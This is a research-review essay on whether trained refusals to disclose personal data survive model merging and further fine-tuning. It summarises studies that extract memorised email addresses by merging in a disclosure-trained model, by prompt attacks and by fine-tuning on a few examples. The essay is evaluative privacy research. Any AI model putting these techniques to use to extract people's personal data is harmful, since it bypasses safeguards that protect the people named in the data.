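Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, measured how averaging models affects memorised text. They fine-tuned three copies of GPT-2 on 3,000 news articles each. All three copies saw the same 1,000 articles, and the rest differed. After ten passes through the data, they averaged the three models and tested how well the merged model retained the shared and unshared articles.

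Their measure compares the likelihoods that the original GPT-2 and the later model assign to a passage. It is 1 for the original model, and lower values mean more memorisation. Each fine-tuned model scored about 0.22 on the articles it was trained on. After the three-way merge, the score was about 0.66 on articles used to train only one model and 0.24 on those used to train all three. The merge therefore reduced memorisation of the unshared articles considerably, but hardly reduced it for the shared ones.

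The researchers repeated the test with two and four models, which allows a check of the linear assumption for memory. The third column below averages the logarithms of the scores that the separate models gave the same articles, which is what the merged model would score if the effects added up. These values are approximate because the published scores are themselves averages over many passages.

| Models merged | Articles one model saw | The same, if effects added linearly | Articles every model saw |
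|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.24 |

In every merge, the model retained more memorised text than the linear sum predicts, but Gemma's safety score fell more than proportionally. If privacy alignment behaves like the safety score and an address behaves like a memorised article, merging would remove the model's tendency to withhold the address faster than it removed the address itself. This inference is a reason to run the experiment, but it combines two studies with different models and measures, so it is too weak to predict the result.

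Another experiment by Zaman and colleagues tested learned rules, which are closer to the withholding itself. They trained BERT, an older model that reads text rather than writing it, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They also planted artificial rules in the training data, such as one special token meaning "negative" and another "positive". When they averaged two models that had learned different rules, the result still classified reviews well but had lost both rules by the point where the models were weighted equally. A rule that both models had learned survived with a small drop in accuracy. An average of six models, each with its own rule, lost nearly all six rules. Declining to give out staff addresses is also a rule, and only one model in the merge considered here has learned it.

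Zaman and colleagues see merging as a possible privacy tool. A developer could split a dataset, train one model on each part and average the models, so that details found in only one part would fade. This would do little to remove an address that appears at the foot of every email a clerk sends, since every part would contain it. The same problem arises with the finance department's model, because both models in that merge have memorized the address. Merging would probably preserve it, but only one of the models was trained to withhold it.

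All of these models were small and old by present standards, and none had preference training. Zaman and colleagues also tested only plain averaging and warn that other methods may behave differently. Task arithmetic at full weight, in particular, doesn't shrink either model's contribution the way averaging does.

### Why a low leak rate can mislead

If a half-and-half merge with the coding model gives out hardly any addresses, merging may have weakened the memorization of those addresses rather than preserved the refusals. The difference matters even at the same leak rate, because weaker memorization protects against someone who simply asks, but some memorization can remain. Zaman and colleagues report that merged GPT-2 models still showed more memorization of their parents' training text than of text that no parent had seen. If the refusals have gone, nothing else prevents a user from extracting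 what remains, and an address that appeared in many records could come out while rarer ones stay hidden.

The amount of fading also depends on the merging recipe. Averaging four models may fade the addresses enough to prevent leaks, but adding a coding task vector to the company's model at full weight doesn't fade them. A team that saw no leaks after the first merge might wrongly conclude that the privacy training was robust enough for the second. The team would therefore have to repeat the comparison with the unprotected copy for each recipe.

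*When Privacy Hurts Mergeability* (2026) points out that merging models trained with differential privacy uses only their finished weights, so their formal guarantees carry over. DPO and KTO provide no such guarantees, which makes it harder to reason about whether their protection survives merging.

A merged model can also leak less because it writes worse. *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* examined sixteen models of 7 to 70 billion parameters under task arithmetic, TIES and a combination of DARE and TIES. Merging to improve alignment could make the text degenerate even when overall scores went up. Reading a sample of ordinary answers from the merged model would catch this.

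## What happens when one of the merged models was trained to disclose?

A partner model trained to answer requests for personal data can undo much or all of the protection from DPO or KTO, even at a merge weight of 0.2. The main evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who directly tested privacy training by DPO and KTO. In the example, this would happen only if somebody had deliberately trained the coding model from the public website to disclose personal data.

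Lu and colleagues trained five chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to memorise 200 name and email pairs and then to withhold them. They did this once with addresses from the Enron corpus and once with invented people, whose addresses combined a name, random digits and a common mail provider. They then merged each protected model, weighted 0.8, with a model trained to disclose (the contributor), weighted 0.2. The contributor's training data contained none of the addresses, so it could make the merged model more likely to answer but could not supply the addresses.

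Before the merge, no model gave more than 3.5% of the addresses. The table shows the percentage each gave exactly after a SLERP merge.

| Protected model | Enron, DPO | Enron, KTO | Invented people, DPO | Invented people, KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 13B | 76.0 | 70.0 | 17.5 | 27.0 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 76.0 | 65.0 | 35.0 | 67.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 76.0 | 41.5 | 59.0 | 34.0 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 76.0 | 54.0 | 12.5 | 32.0 |
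| Mistral 7B | 76.0 | 70.0 | 88.5 | 68.0 |

These figures come from a preprint of February 2025. Lu and colleagues published the study that November at EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

Even at the lowest rate, 12.5% for Gemma, a model that had disclosed no addresses now disclosed 25 out of 200. Task arithmetic gave similar results in most cases, but the rate was 32.5% instead of 59% for DeepSeek with DPO on the invented people, and 46% instead of 65% for Qwen with KTO on the Enron addresses. The two methods should produce almost the same weights when the merge weights add up to 1. Gaps this large suggest that small differences in the weights can change the result considerably, or that single runs are noisy. Lu and colleagues report only one figure per setting, so it's hard to tell which.

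### Five identical results

With DPO, all five models gave exactly 152 of the 200 Enron addresses (76%). If each model had failed on its own random selection of people, the counts would typically have varied by about six. A ceiling in the data is a more likely explanation. Perhaps 48 of the items could never count as correct, for instance because two people in the sample had the same name. Merging itself can't have caused the ceiling, because Mistral gave 88.5% of the invented people's addresses. Lu and colleagues don't discuss the identical counts.

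If 76% was the highest possible score, none of DPO's protection remained on this dataset. In that case, the result can't show which of the five models was most resistant, or whether a much weaker contributor would have done as much damage.

### DPO compared with KTO

Neither KTO nor DPO is consistently more durable. KTO looks more durable on the Enron addresses, where the KTO-trained models leaked less in all five cases, with an average of 60% against 76% for DPO. On the invented people, the KTO-trained models leaked more in three of the five cases, and the averages were close, at 46% for KTO and 43% for DPO. Task arithmetic produced the same split, but with a wider gap on the invented people, at 48% for KTO and 38% for DPO.

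The comparison may also have been unfair to one of the two methods. On the Enron data, Lu and colleagues trained DPO and KTO with the same learning rate, but Ethayarajh's group found that KTO works best at two to ten times DPO's rate, so different settings could have changed the ranking. KTO's lower leakage on the Enron addresses could mean that the model still refuses to disclose them or that training damaged its memory of them.

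The preprint's commentary attributes an extraction rate above 88% to KTO, but the results show that rate for DPO on Mistral. KTO's rate never went above 70%.

### Why leakage rises and then falls

Lu and colleagues also varied the contributor's share of the weight in merges with Qwen, giving the rest to the protected model. They again used invented people but asked for more types of data. The table gives the percentage of items disclosed exactly.

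| Contributor's weight | Street address | Email | Phone number | Social Security number | Bitcoin address |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 47.5 | 35.0 | 17.0 | 35.5 | 33.5 |
| 0.25 | 65.0 | 53.5 | 17.0 | 36.0 | 16.5 |
| 0.30 | 55.0 | 36.0 | 8.5 | 35.0 | 2.0 |

To disclose an item, the merged model has to answer instead of refusing, and the answer has to be right. The extraction rate is therefore a product:

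$$E = A \times R$$

where $A$ is the share of requests that the model answers and $R$ is the share of those answers that are correct. Increasing the contributor's weight raises $A$, because the tendency to refuse gets weaker. It also takes weight away from the only model that has memorised the data, which lowers $R$.

Suppose $A$ rises from 50% to 75% to 90% over the three settings while $R$ falls from 95% to 87% to 61%. Their products are about 47.5%, 65% and 55%, as in the street address column. Many other combinations would fit equally well, because the study doesn't report $A$ and $R$ separately.

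Lu and colleagues give the same explanation. The merged model still refuses some requests when the contributor's share is small, and it loses the memorised details and makes them up when the share is large. They put the limits for this share at roughly 0.05, below which the merged model refuses requests, and 0.4, above which too little of the protected model remains.

With 200 people, the rise in street addresses is clear, but the fall from 65% to 55% is close to what chance could produce. The emails and bitcoin addresses are better evidence that memorization weakens. Bitcoin addresses leaked less at 0.25 than at 0.20, and almost none leaked at 0.30. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the addresses' mix of capitals, small letters and digits, which gives the model nothing to guess from.

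Length matters too, because one wrong character prevents an exact match. Suppose the merge lowers the chance of getting each unpredictable piece right to 90%. A random string of 33 characters, such as a bitcoin address, would be reproduced exactly only 3% of the time. The invented street addresses combine a house number with a street, a street type and a city from short lists. If that makes seven unpredictable pieces, they would be reproduced exactly 48% of the time. Ruth Calder's email address would probably behave more like a street address than a bitcoin address, especially if it contained her name.

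Some three-model merges help separate the two effects. Lu and colleagues kept the protected model at 0.8 and split the remaining 0.2 equally between the contributor and the original model that both came from. Email disclosure fell from 35% to 12.5%, and street address disclosure from 47.5% to 35.5%. The contributor's smaller share is the obvious reason, since the protected model's share stayed the same, but the merging method may also have changed because SLERP handles only two models at a time.

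The leak rate for Bitcoin addresses followed the protected model's share more closely. It was 33.5% and 25% when that share was 0.8, and 2% and 0% when it was 0.7, regardless of the contributor's share.

### Refusals or wrong answers?

The low rates for invented people's emails could mean that many refusals survived, or that the models answered and got the address wrong. Lu and colleagues favour the second explanation, saying that a model may get the mail provider right but not the random digits.

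Another of their tests supports this. They merged a DPO-trained Llama model with a contributor that could also write code, at a weight of 0.4. The merged model gave 27% of the email addresses exactly, but its answers averaged 59% on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the correct address. The inexact answers must therefore have averaged about 44%. A refusal shares almost no words with an email address, so many of these answers were probably addresses with errors.

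A separate test on Llama at the usual weight of 0.2 gave 17% on both measures, so its failures earned no partial credit, as one would expect if they were refusals. The two tests fit the idea that refusals break down before memory fades. But the second test doesn't fit Lu and colleagues' account of the errors, and the contributing models differed between the tests. Counting the refusals in each merge would settle whether the idea is right.

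That separate test also compared a contributor trained on the names of the people the tester would ask about with one trained only on other people's names. The second did slightly worse on street addresses (70.5% against 73.5%) but better on emails (36% against 17%). A contributor therefore doesn't need to train on the names of the people it will expose. This fits the earlier suggestion that preference training teaches a general tendency to refuse, which a general tendency to answer can cancel.

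### What the experiment lacks

Lu and colleagues confirmed that the models had memorised the addresses, but they don't report the extraction rate before DPO or KTO, so retention can't be calculated. If Llama gave every Enron address before DPO, the 76% after the merge would mean that 24% of the reduction remained. If it gave 76% to begin with, none of the reduction remained. Gemma's 12.5% on the invented people may not show strong protection. If Gemma could recall only 20% of those addresses to begin with, retention would be 37.5%.

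They also didn't merge an unprotected copy with the contributor, so we can't tell how much the privacy training still helped after merging. Nor did they merge a protected model with only a harmless partner, since the three-way merges that included the harmless original model always included the contributor too. The results therefore show that DPO and KTO can fail when a protected model is merged with one trained to disclose, but not how much of the failure would have happened in any merge.

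### A harmless partner for comparison

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs*, did include a harmless model in the merge, but none of their models had DPO or KTO privacy training, so the study is only indirect evidence about withholding. They fine-tuned four models of about two to four billion parameters on Enron emails, human rights court cases or the AI4Privacy collection. They then merged each one, in equal parts, with a model trained to answer requests for personal data. To test the merged model, they showed it a passage with the personal details blanked out and asked for the missing names, dates, places or contact details.

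The table gives the percentage of details recovered, averaged over the three collections. The harmless partners specialised in mathematics, coding or medicine.

| Partner | Llama-3.2 3B | Gemma-2 2B | Phi-3.5-mini | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Harmless specialist | 2.7 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Trained to disclose | 15.8 | 18.9 | 12.1 | 13.2 |

Merging alone didn't increase disclosure, which is mildly reassuring about the coding model in the example. But these models had no trained refusals for merging to remove, and the requests were a weak test of what they remembered. When the tester supplied the text that came before each detail, the unmerged models completed the detail correctly 9.8% of the time on average. After the merge with the disclosing partner, the models disclosed far more on request, but their accuracy on this test fell to 5.4%, probably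 because the merge halved the weight of the model that had memorised the texts.

According to the abstract, personal-data leakage rose by 3.9% on average and membership leakage by 17.4%. The second figure must be in percentage points. Membership leakage is measured as AUROC, here on a scale from 0 to 100, and it rose from about 50.2 to 67.4 on the study's own requests. That is an increase of 17.25 points, or 34% in relative terms.

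The 3.9% figure is harder to explain. On the study's own requests, the extraction rate rose from 2.3% to 15.0%, an increase of 12.7 points, or about 550% in relative terms. Across all three ways of asking that the study tried, the average rise was 3.2 points. None of these figures matches 3.9%. The 12.7-point rise is the better measure of the effect of merging with the model trained to disclose.

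Existing membership attacks that read a model's probabilities scored between about 73 and 78 before the merge, and their scores mostly changed little after it. The merge mainly let an outsider who could see only the model's text learn some of what someone with the weights could already find out.

Some of the recovered details may have been guesses, since the easiest to recover were places in the emails and court cases and gender in AI4Privacy, and both have few likely values. The contributor had also been trained on other texts from the same collections, so some of the right answers may have come from it. Guo and colleagues used no decoys and didn't test the contributor alone. Lu and colleagues' result is less open to this objection because their invented emails contained random digits.

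Guo and colleagues compared four merging methods, and TIES led to the most leakage of personal data. TIES trims small weight changes, and the contributor's training evidently survived the trimming. Privacy training by DPO might not, so TIES could be an especially bad choice for this kind of merge.

Adding harmless models to the merge reduced the leak. For Llama on the Enron emails, extraction fell from 27.4% with only the disclosing model as partner to 16.5%, 11.4% and 8.7% as the researchers added models for mathematics, coding and medicine, but it stayed well above the 3.3% measured before any merge. They attribute the drop to the added models diluting the disclosing model, but a larger merge would normally dilute the private model's memory as well.

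### Would the team notice?

A team would probably test a coding model on coding before merging it, but that test wouldn't reveal that the model had been trained to disclose personal details. Guo and colleagues also trained their disclosing models in a real speciality. For Gemma, the merged model scored 43.2% on mathematics questions, compared with 41.8% after a merge with a harmless specialist, and still disclosed 18.8% of the personal details.

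Lu and colleagues' skilled contributors did less well, but some would still have passed. With the coding contributor, the merged model solved 20.1% of the problems in one coding test, compared with 23.8% for the original coding model, and did equally well on another. With a mathematical contributor, the merged model scored 44.8% on school mathematics problems, compared with 64.2% for the original specialist, and disclosed 46% of the emails. A contributor for following instructions lost more than half of its performance on its own speciality. The team in the example might reject that last model for being mediocre, but would have no such reason to reject the coding one.

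## Does further training bring memorised personal data back?

Further training can make a model disclose personal data that it had memorised but rarely gave out, even when the new training data contains none of it. In the clearest case, Zhang and Mireshghallah trained a large model by reinforcement learning on factual questions, and the number of real email addresses it could recall more than doubled. Before this, the model had received only general instruction and safety training. No published experiment seems to have trained a model with DPO or KTO to withhold personal data, trained it again on something harmless, and then measured disclosure. In the nearest test, which used a form of unlearning closely related to DPO, almost none of the unlearned information returned.

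Suppose the second team in the example takes the company's model, which declines to give out Ruth Calder's address, and trains it further on its own data instead of merging it with another model.

### Three causes of renewed disclosure

As with merging, the extraction rate is the product of $A$, the share of requests that the model answers, and $R$, the share of those answers that are correct. Further training can raise $A$ by weakening the model's tendency to withhold data. It can raise $R$ by strengthening recall or, if the new text contains all or part of the address, by teaching the data again. In the latter case, the address may come from the new text rather than the old memory.

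| Cause | How it could happen in the example | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker withholding | The team trains on support chats in which the assistant always answers | The privacy-trained model discloses more, but a copy without privacy training doesn't |
| Stronger recall | The team trains on quiz questions | The copy without privacy training also discloses more, and the new data contains no staff records |
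| Reteaching | The new data includes a staff directory | A model that never saw the original records gains about as much |

Better guessing after further training can look like the return of memorised data. A model that learns from a few examples that a company's email addresses follow the pattern "first name, dot, last name" will produce many correct addresses without having memorised them. Testing with decoy records can reveal this, as can a comparison with a model that never saw the real records.

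### Reinforcement learning on harmless facts

Zhang and Mireshghallah used 1,052 short questions with answers from Wikipedia, many of them about obscure people and things. The models wrote 16 answers to each question. An answer scored 1 if it contained the correct fact, 0.1 if it didn't, and 0 if it was empty. The training method, GRPO, compares each score $r_i$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its group:

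$$a_i = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes an answer more likely if its $a_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If 2 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an $a_i$ of about +2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. If none is correct and none is empty, all 16 have the same score and the model learns nothing from the question. The model therefore learns mostly from questions about facts it can already recall some of the time. The researchers left out the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model.

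They then asked the models for the addresses of 200 named people from the Enron emails, using five wordings and sampling ten answers for each. In a separate test, they gave no names and asked for any Enron addresses.

| Model | Named people's addresses, before | After | Real addresses listed freely, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% | 5.0% | 0 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 5.0% | 13.5% | 5 | 65 |
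| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.5% | 37.0% | 50 | 83 |

Counted in people, the increases are from 1 to 10 for the smallest model, from 10 to 27 for the middle one and from 31 to 74 for the largest. The largest model gained the most addresses, although the smallest had the largest relative increase.

Reteaching can't explain this, because the questions contained no email addresses. Guessing is also unlikely to explain it, because the models never produced the addresses of the 100 invented people, and the share of DeepSeek's freely listed addresses that were real hardly changed, from 82.0% to 82.2%. Zero successes in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so the test with invented people is much stronger evidence against guessing for DeepSeek, which gained 21.5 points, than for Qwen3-8B, which gained 4.5.

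The remaining explanations are weaker withholding and stronger recall. The refusal rate fell from 86.3% to 81.2% in Qwen3-8B and from 12.9% to 7.3% in Qwen3.5, and stayed at 8.8% in DeepSeek. DeepSeek answered about 91% of the time both before and after, so its $R$ rose roughly from 17% to 41%. Qwen3-8B answered 14% of requests before and 19% after, about 1.4 times as many, but its extraction rate rose tenfold, so fewer refusals can explain only a small part of that rise.

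### Why refusal rates missed the change

DeepSeek rarely refused before the reinforcement learning, but its answers were usually wrong. Afterwards, more of them were correct, a change that counting phrases such as "I can't" would not detect.

Even a high refusal rate offers little protection when someone can ask repeatedly. If Qwen3-8B's refusals were independent, ten attempts would have produced at least one answer 77% of the time before the training and 87% after it. Disclosure was limited mainly because the model rarely gave the right address when it did answer.

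A small improvement in access to stored facts could be enough to bring memorised personal data back. Zhang and Mireshghallah cite other research in which reinforcement learning shifted probability towards answers a model could already give. Suppose a model gives someone's address once in 500 answers. Ten attempts then have about a 2% chance of producing it. If training on other facts raises the rate to once in 100, the chance rises to almost 10%. The model would have learned nothing new about that person, only become better at recalling stored facts when asked about a name.

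The questions may have given the model unusually relevant practice. Zhang and Mireshghallah describe them as free of personal data, but the example they print asks for a named person's birthday, which is similar to asking for a named person's email address. They didn't repeat the experiment with mathematics or code, so it isn't clear whether the most common kind of reinforcement learning would have the same effect.

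The scoring rule may also have contributed. An answer earned full marks if the correct fact appeared anywhere in it, so a model could score higher by naming several possibilities. If it then listed several addresses when answering the email questions, it would get more of them right without having memorised any address better. Counting the addresses in each answer would show whether this happened.

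The reported rises in recall are also somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers tested each model repeatedly during a single training run and reported the version with the highest recall, and these readings are noisy. This could matter for Qwen3-8B, where the whole rise is nine people, but it can't plausibly account for DeepSeek's rise of 43.

Another reason to doubt that this is stronger recall is that instruction training may have taught these models to give vague or invented addresses where the pre-trained model would have given real ones. The models would then have been withholding addresses without refusing, and reinforcement learning might have undone this. Testing the pre-trained versions would help to settle the question. If they recalled as many addresses as the final models did, reinforcement learning might only have restored what instruction training had suppressed.

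### Books that came back after fine-tuning

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for copyrighted books in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, then gave the models summaries from books outside the fine-tuning data. They measured coverage, the share of a book's words that fell within an exact match of at least five words in any of 100 samples per passage.

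Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's coverage averaged 7.4% and its longest match was 26 words. After the researchers fine-tuned the three models only on novels by Haruki Murakami, coverage of books by other authors averaged 48.5%. Of the covered words, 77% were in matches of five to nine words, which are weaker evidence of memorisation. Long matches are hard to explain without memorisation, and GPT-4o reproduced 69% of *Coraline* in matches of more than 50 words.

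For Llama-3.1-405B, the researchers could measure coverage of the same books at three stages. It reached 92% in the pre-trained model, fell to between 10.5% and 24.5% after instruction training, and rose to between 49.7% and 80.3% after fine-tuning. Instruction training had evidently suppressed the memorised text without removing it. Coverage after fine-tuning didn't exceed the pre-trained model's maximum, so weaker suppression is enough to explain the rise, without recall becoming stronger than it was originally.

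Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o followed the instruction and wrote a passage that fitted the plot, but in its own words, so the withholding here also did not come mainly from refusals.

Not every kind of fine-tuning reverses this. Models fine-tuned on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels reproduced *The Handmaid's Tale* about as well as those fine-tuned on Murakami's, but models fine-tuned on machine-written stories reproduced very little of it. Liu and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning text must overlap with the pre-training data to bring memorised text back. But the machine-written stories probably differed from Woolf's novels in style, as well as being new to the models, and a model trained to write simple stories is unlikely to produce Margaret Atwood's sentences. Good novels written after the models' pre-training would have been a better control.

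If the conclusion holds for personal data, the subject of the new training matters more than its amount. A team that fine-tunes the company's model on Python code would be less likely to bring back Ruth Calder's address than one that fine-tunes it on other office emails. The comparison with books is loose, though, because Liu and colleagues found higher coverage for more popular books, which appear in many places online, whereas her address appears only in one company's records.

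### Aligned production models

Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, tested whether alignment had removed memorised text from the chat model GPT-3.5-turbo. When they prompted it with random snippets of Wikipedia, only 0.02% of its output tokens were part of a run of 50 or more tokens that appeared word for word in a large collection of web text. The figure was at least 0.85% for a related model that had not been trained for conversation.

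*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) first described an attack that uses prompts alone to push a chat model out of its usual behaviour. Under this attack, the model produced memorised text 150 times as often as before, and some of that text contained personal information. The attack didn't change the weights, so it can't have strengthened the model's memory of the text or retaught it. This is the clearest evidence in this group that a model can withhold text it still has in its weights.

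The other attack fine-tuned the chat model to continue text instead of conversing, and it recovered training data in more than 23% of attempts. This is consistent with fine-tuning weakening the model's tendency to withhold memorised text, but other effects may have contributed. The fine-tuned model produced memorised text over 900 times as often as the original chat model, compared with a 40-fold gap between the two unmodified models. Fine-tuning may have made the model better at reciting as well as less inclined to chat. The experiments date from late 2023 and early 2024, and OpenAI has since blocked the prompting attack.

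### Addresses a model seems to have forgotten

In *The Janus Interface*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023) studied a GPT-2 model that was never trained to withhold anything, so weaker withholding can't explain any return of personal data. They trained the model on texts containing personal data, then on Wikipedia articles until it had apparently forgotten the data. Finally, they fine-tuned it on 30 of the original pairs of name and personal detail and asked it for the others.

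The largest model produced 35% of the Enron addresses. Chen and colleagues warn that this may overestimate the effect, because many of those addresses follow a pattern that the model could learn from 30 examples. For people in the same emails whose addresses weren't at Enron, the figure was 3.7%. In a separate collection, the attack recovered 2.1% of Social Security numbers. Nobody can work out a nine-digit number from a username, so this is better evidence that memorised data came back than the 35% for Enron addresses, unless the collection repeated the same numbers.

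They also compared the model's internal responses to the name and address pairs at each stage. Training on Wikipedia had changed the last layer most and left the earlier layers largely unchanged. Fine-tuning on a few pairs brought the last layer back towards its earlier state. Training on Wikipedia had apparently disrupted the final step of producing the addresses more than it had erased the stored addresses.

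The best-known result in "The Janus Interface" is also its hardest to interpret. GPT-3.5-turbo gave 699 of 1,000 Enron email addresses after being fine-tuned on ten. Fine-tuning could have weakened the model's safety training, improved its recall and shown it the pattern of the addresses, and the experiment can't show how much each effect contributed.

In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) added the missing comparison with a model that had never seen the addresses. They trained six models of up to 4 billion parameters on 3,000 Enron pairs, then on Wikipedia text until direct recall had fallen. Next, they trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, on 50 of the model's own answers, without checking whether any were right. The table gives the percentage of 100 target addresses that GPT-2 Medium produced.

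| Model and adapter | Without the adapter | With the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Had learned the target addresses | 42 | 63 |
| Had never seen them, same adapter | 13 | 13 |
| Had learned them, adapter trained only on unfamiliar people | 42 | 57 |

The model that had never seen the addresses could guess 13% of them, and the adapter didn't help it guess more. The increase from 42% to 63% therefore seems to depend on earlier exposure to the addresses. In the last row, none of the target addresses appeared in the adapter's training data or in the answers the researchers used to choose the adapter, so reteaching isn't a good explanation either.

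The control has a weakness. The researchers trained the adapter on the model that had learned the addresses, then attached it to the other model without further training. An adapter may work less well on weights it wasn't trained with, so a poor fit could explain part of the difference. Training a new adapter on the second model would have been fairer.

Recovery also depends on what the address looks like. In a related test, Li and colleagues gave invented people addresses made of 12 random characters. The model produced 95% of these addresses after learning them, 1% after training on Wikipedia text and 2% after the attempt at recovery. In the main test, by contrast, the researchers had derived the people's names from their addresses, so every name contained strong clues to the address.

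This is close to what Luo's group found about overlap between prompts and addresses. A weak memory and a good clue may together produce an address when neither would alone. Further training could well bring back Ruth Calder's address if it begins with "ruth.calder", but a random string is more likely to stay forgotten.

### Later text that supplies the missing pieces

Further training can bring back a memorised address even if the new data doesn't contain all of it. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted real Enron addresses into Wikipedia text, each appearing once, and fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on that text. After every tenth of the training, they prompted the model with the same 25,000 short pieces of web text and recorded which addresses it produced.

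The model didn't reproduce some addresses just after training on them, but did after further training on other text. Borkar and colleagues call this assisted memorisation, and it accounted for up to a third of the memorisation they observed. They found the same trend in other models and data, including Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2B and a collection of legal texts.

To find out what the later text contributed, they repeated parts of the training with changes. For four of the addresses, they replaced the later text with other text from the same source, and the model produced the address in about 36% of the trials. When they instead kept the original text but removed everything that overlapped with the names in the addresses, only 10 of the 177 addresses that had surfaced late still did.

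If overlapping names made no difference, roughly 36% of the 177 addresses, or about 63, might have surfaced anyway. Only ten did, although the 36% estimate comes from so few addresses that the comparison is rough. The later text seems to have taught the model fragments, such as a first name or surname, that completed addresses it had partly learned.

The company could search its new data for Ruth Calder's address, find nothing, and still help to bring the address back by training on messages from other people called Ruth or Calder. Borkar and colleagues also fine-tuned new copies of the model on larger and larger sets of addresses. The addresses in the smallest set became over seven times as easy to extract when the model was trained on all the addresses, even though each person's own data hadn't changed. None of these experiments included training to refuse, so they can show reteaching and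 changes in recall, but not whether a model has become less likely to withhold what it remembers.

Ordinary instruction training can also leave the amount of disclosure largely unchanged. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) tested a diffusion model, which fills in blanks across a text instead of writing from left to right. The model learned the Enron emails and was then trained on a general set of instructions and replies. Most of the personal data that could be extracted before this further training could still be extracted afterwards, so a team can't rely on its own fine-tuning to prevent disclosure of the addresses.

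### The nearest test of a privacy stage

Szep and colleagues measured disclosure before fine-tuning, after it and after DPO, but they didn't then train the DPO models further. The nearest substitute is another of the tests by Li and colleagues, in which they first suppressed the addresses by negative preference optimisation (NPO). This is an unlearning method derived from DPO. It keeps the term for the rejected answer and drops the one for the preferred answer:

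$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y$ is the answer containing the address. The push against this answer weakens as its probability falls, as in DPO. Unlike DPO, the method doesn't teach the model what to say instead.

After moderate NPO, the model gave 71.0% of the addresses, and after the recovery method it gave 71.3%. After stronger NPO, it gave 32.0% both before and after recovery. The method had brought back addresses lost through unrelated training, but it had almost no effect on addresses that NPO, a DPO-like loss, was used to suppress.

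This is only modestly encouraging for DPO, because a model that still gives 32% of the addresses isn't well protected to begin with. The recovery method also relied on the model's own answers, which may be poor training material once NPO has distorted them. Li and colleagues don't claim that unlearning is robust in general. In their other tests, fine-tuning on real pairs recovered more addresses than fine-tuning on the model's own answers, by 3 to 6 points in the three GPT-2 models. In OPT-1.3B, real pairs raised recovery from 21% to 70%, compared with 30% for the model's own answers.

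The test also doesn't show how further training would affect refusals. The company's model had probably memorised Ruth Calder's address thoroughly before DPO taught it to decline. Suppose it now answers 2% of requests for staff addresses and 90% of those answers are right, so it discloses the correct address in 1.8% of cases. Perfect recall would raise that only to 2%. If further training made it answer half the requests with the same accuracy, the figure would be 45%. For an address like hers, the main danger is that the model will refuse less often. Better recall matters more for people whose details the model has only partly memorised.

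The experiments on personal data provide the least evidence about that danger. Zhang and Mireshghallah's models mostly kept whatever tendency to refuse they had, but that tendency came from general safety training, and nothing in the new questions would have trained it away. Qi's group saw refusals of harmful requests collapse within a few updates, but they trained on examples chosen to break those refusals. Fine-tuning the company's model on ordinary work falls somewhere between those two cases.

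## Does fine-tuning damage a model's judgement about what to share?

Fine-tuning on harmless-looking data can badly damage a model's judgement about what to share if the examples reward it for using whatever information is at hand. Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Collapse*, fine-tuned six models on 3,000 office tasks. On average, the models rejected an inappropriate disclosure in 84% of test scenarios before the fine-tuning and 22% after it. They had general safety training but no privacy training by DPO or KTO, so the evidence is indirect.

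Recall of memorised data plays no part here, because the private information is in the model's context, such as an inbox or stored notes.

### One fact, two recipients

Suppose Ruth Calder has migraines and an AI assistant manages her email. The assistant should mention the migraines when it books an appointment with her doctor, but not when it asks her employer to move a meeting. Only the recipient differs between the two messages, not the fact or the person it concerns.

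Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity attributes the difference to the norms of each setting. A doctor needs health details to treat a patient, but an employer doesn't need them to move a meeting. *Privacy Bias in Language Models* (2024) points out that changing any one feature of an information flow, even the terms of sharing, creates a new flow that could break a norm. The doctor may send Ruth Calder's records to a specialist who will treat her, but not to the same specialist for use in an advertisement.

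Norms can also call for disclosure. *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024) stresses that society depends on both positive and negative rules about personal information. An assistant that hid the migraines from her doctor would also fail her.

Goel and colleagues used two benchmarks built on this theory. PrivacyLens has 493 scenarios drawn from privacy law, surveys of ordinary people and the research literature. In one, a bank manager asks his assistant to send his son some insights on saving for a school project, and the manager's notes contain a customer's balance of more than $500,000. CIMemories gives the model a long-term memory of roughly 100 facts about an invented user, and the model must then write a message for a particular purpose, such as a loan application.

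*Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models* (2025) criticises this kind of research for treating laws and survey answers as the norms themselves. The criticism is fair when the claim is that a model has good judgement, but it matters less when the same model's answers are compared before and after fine-tuning.

### The office tasks

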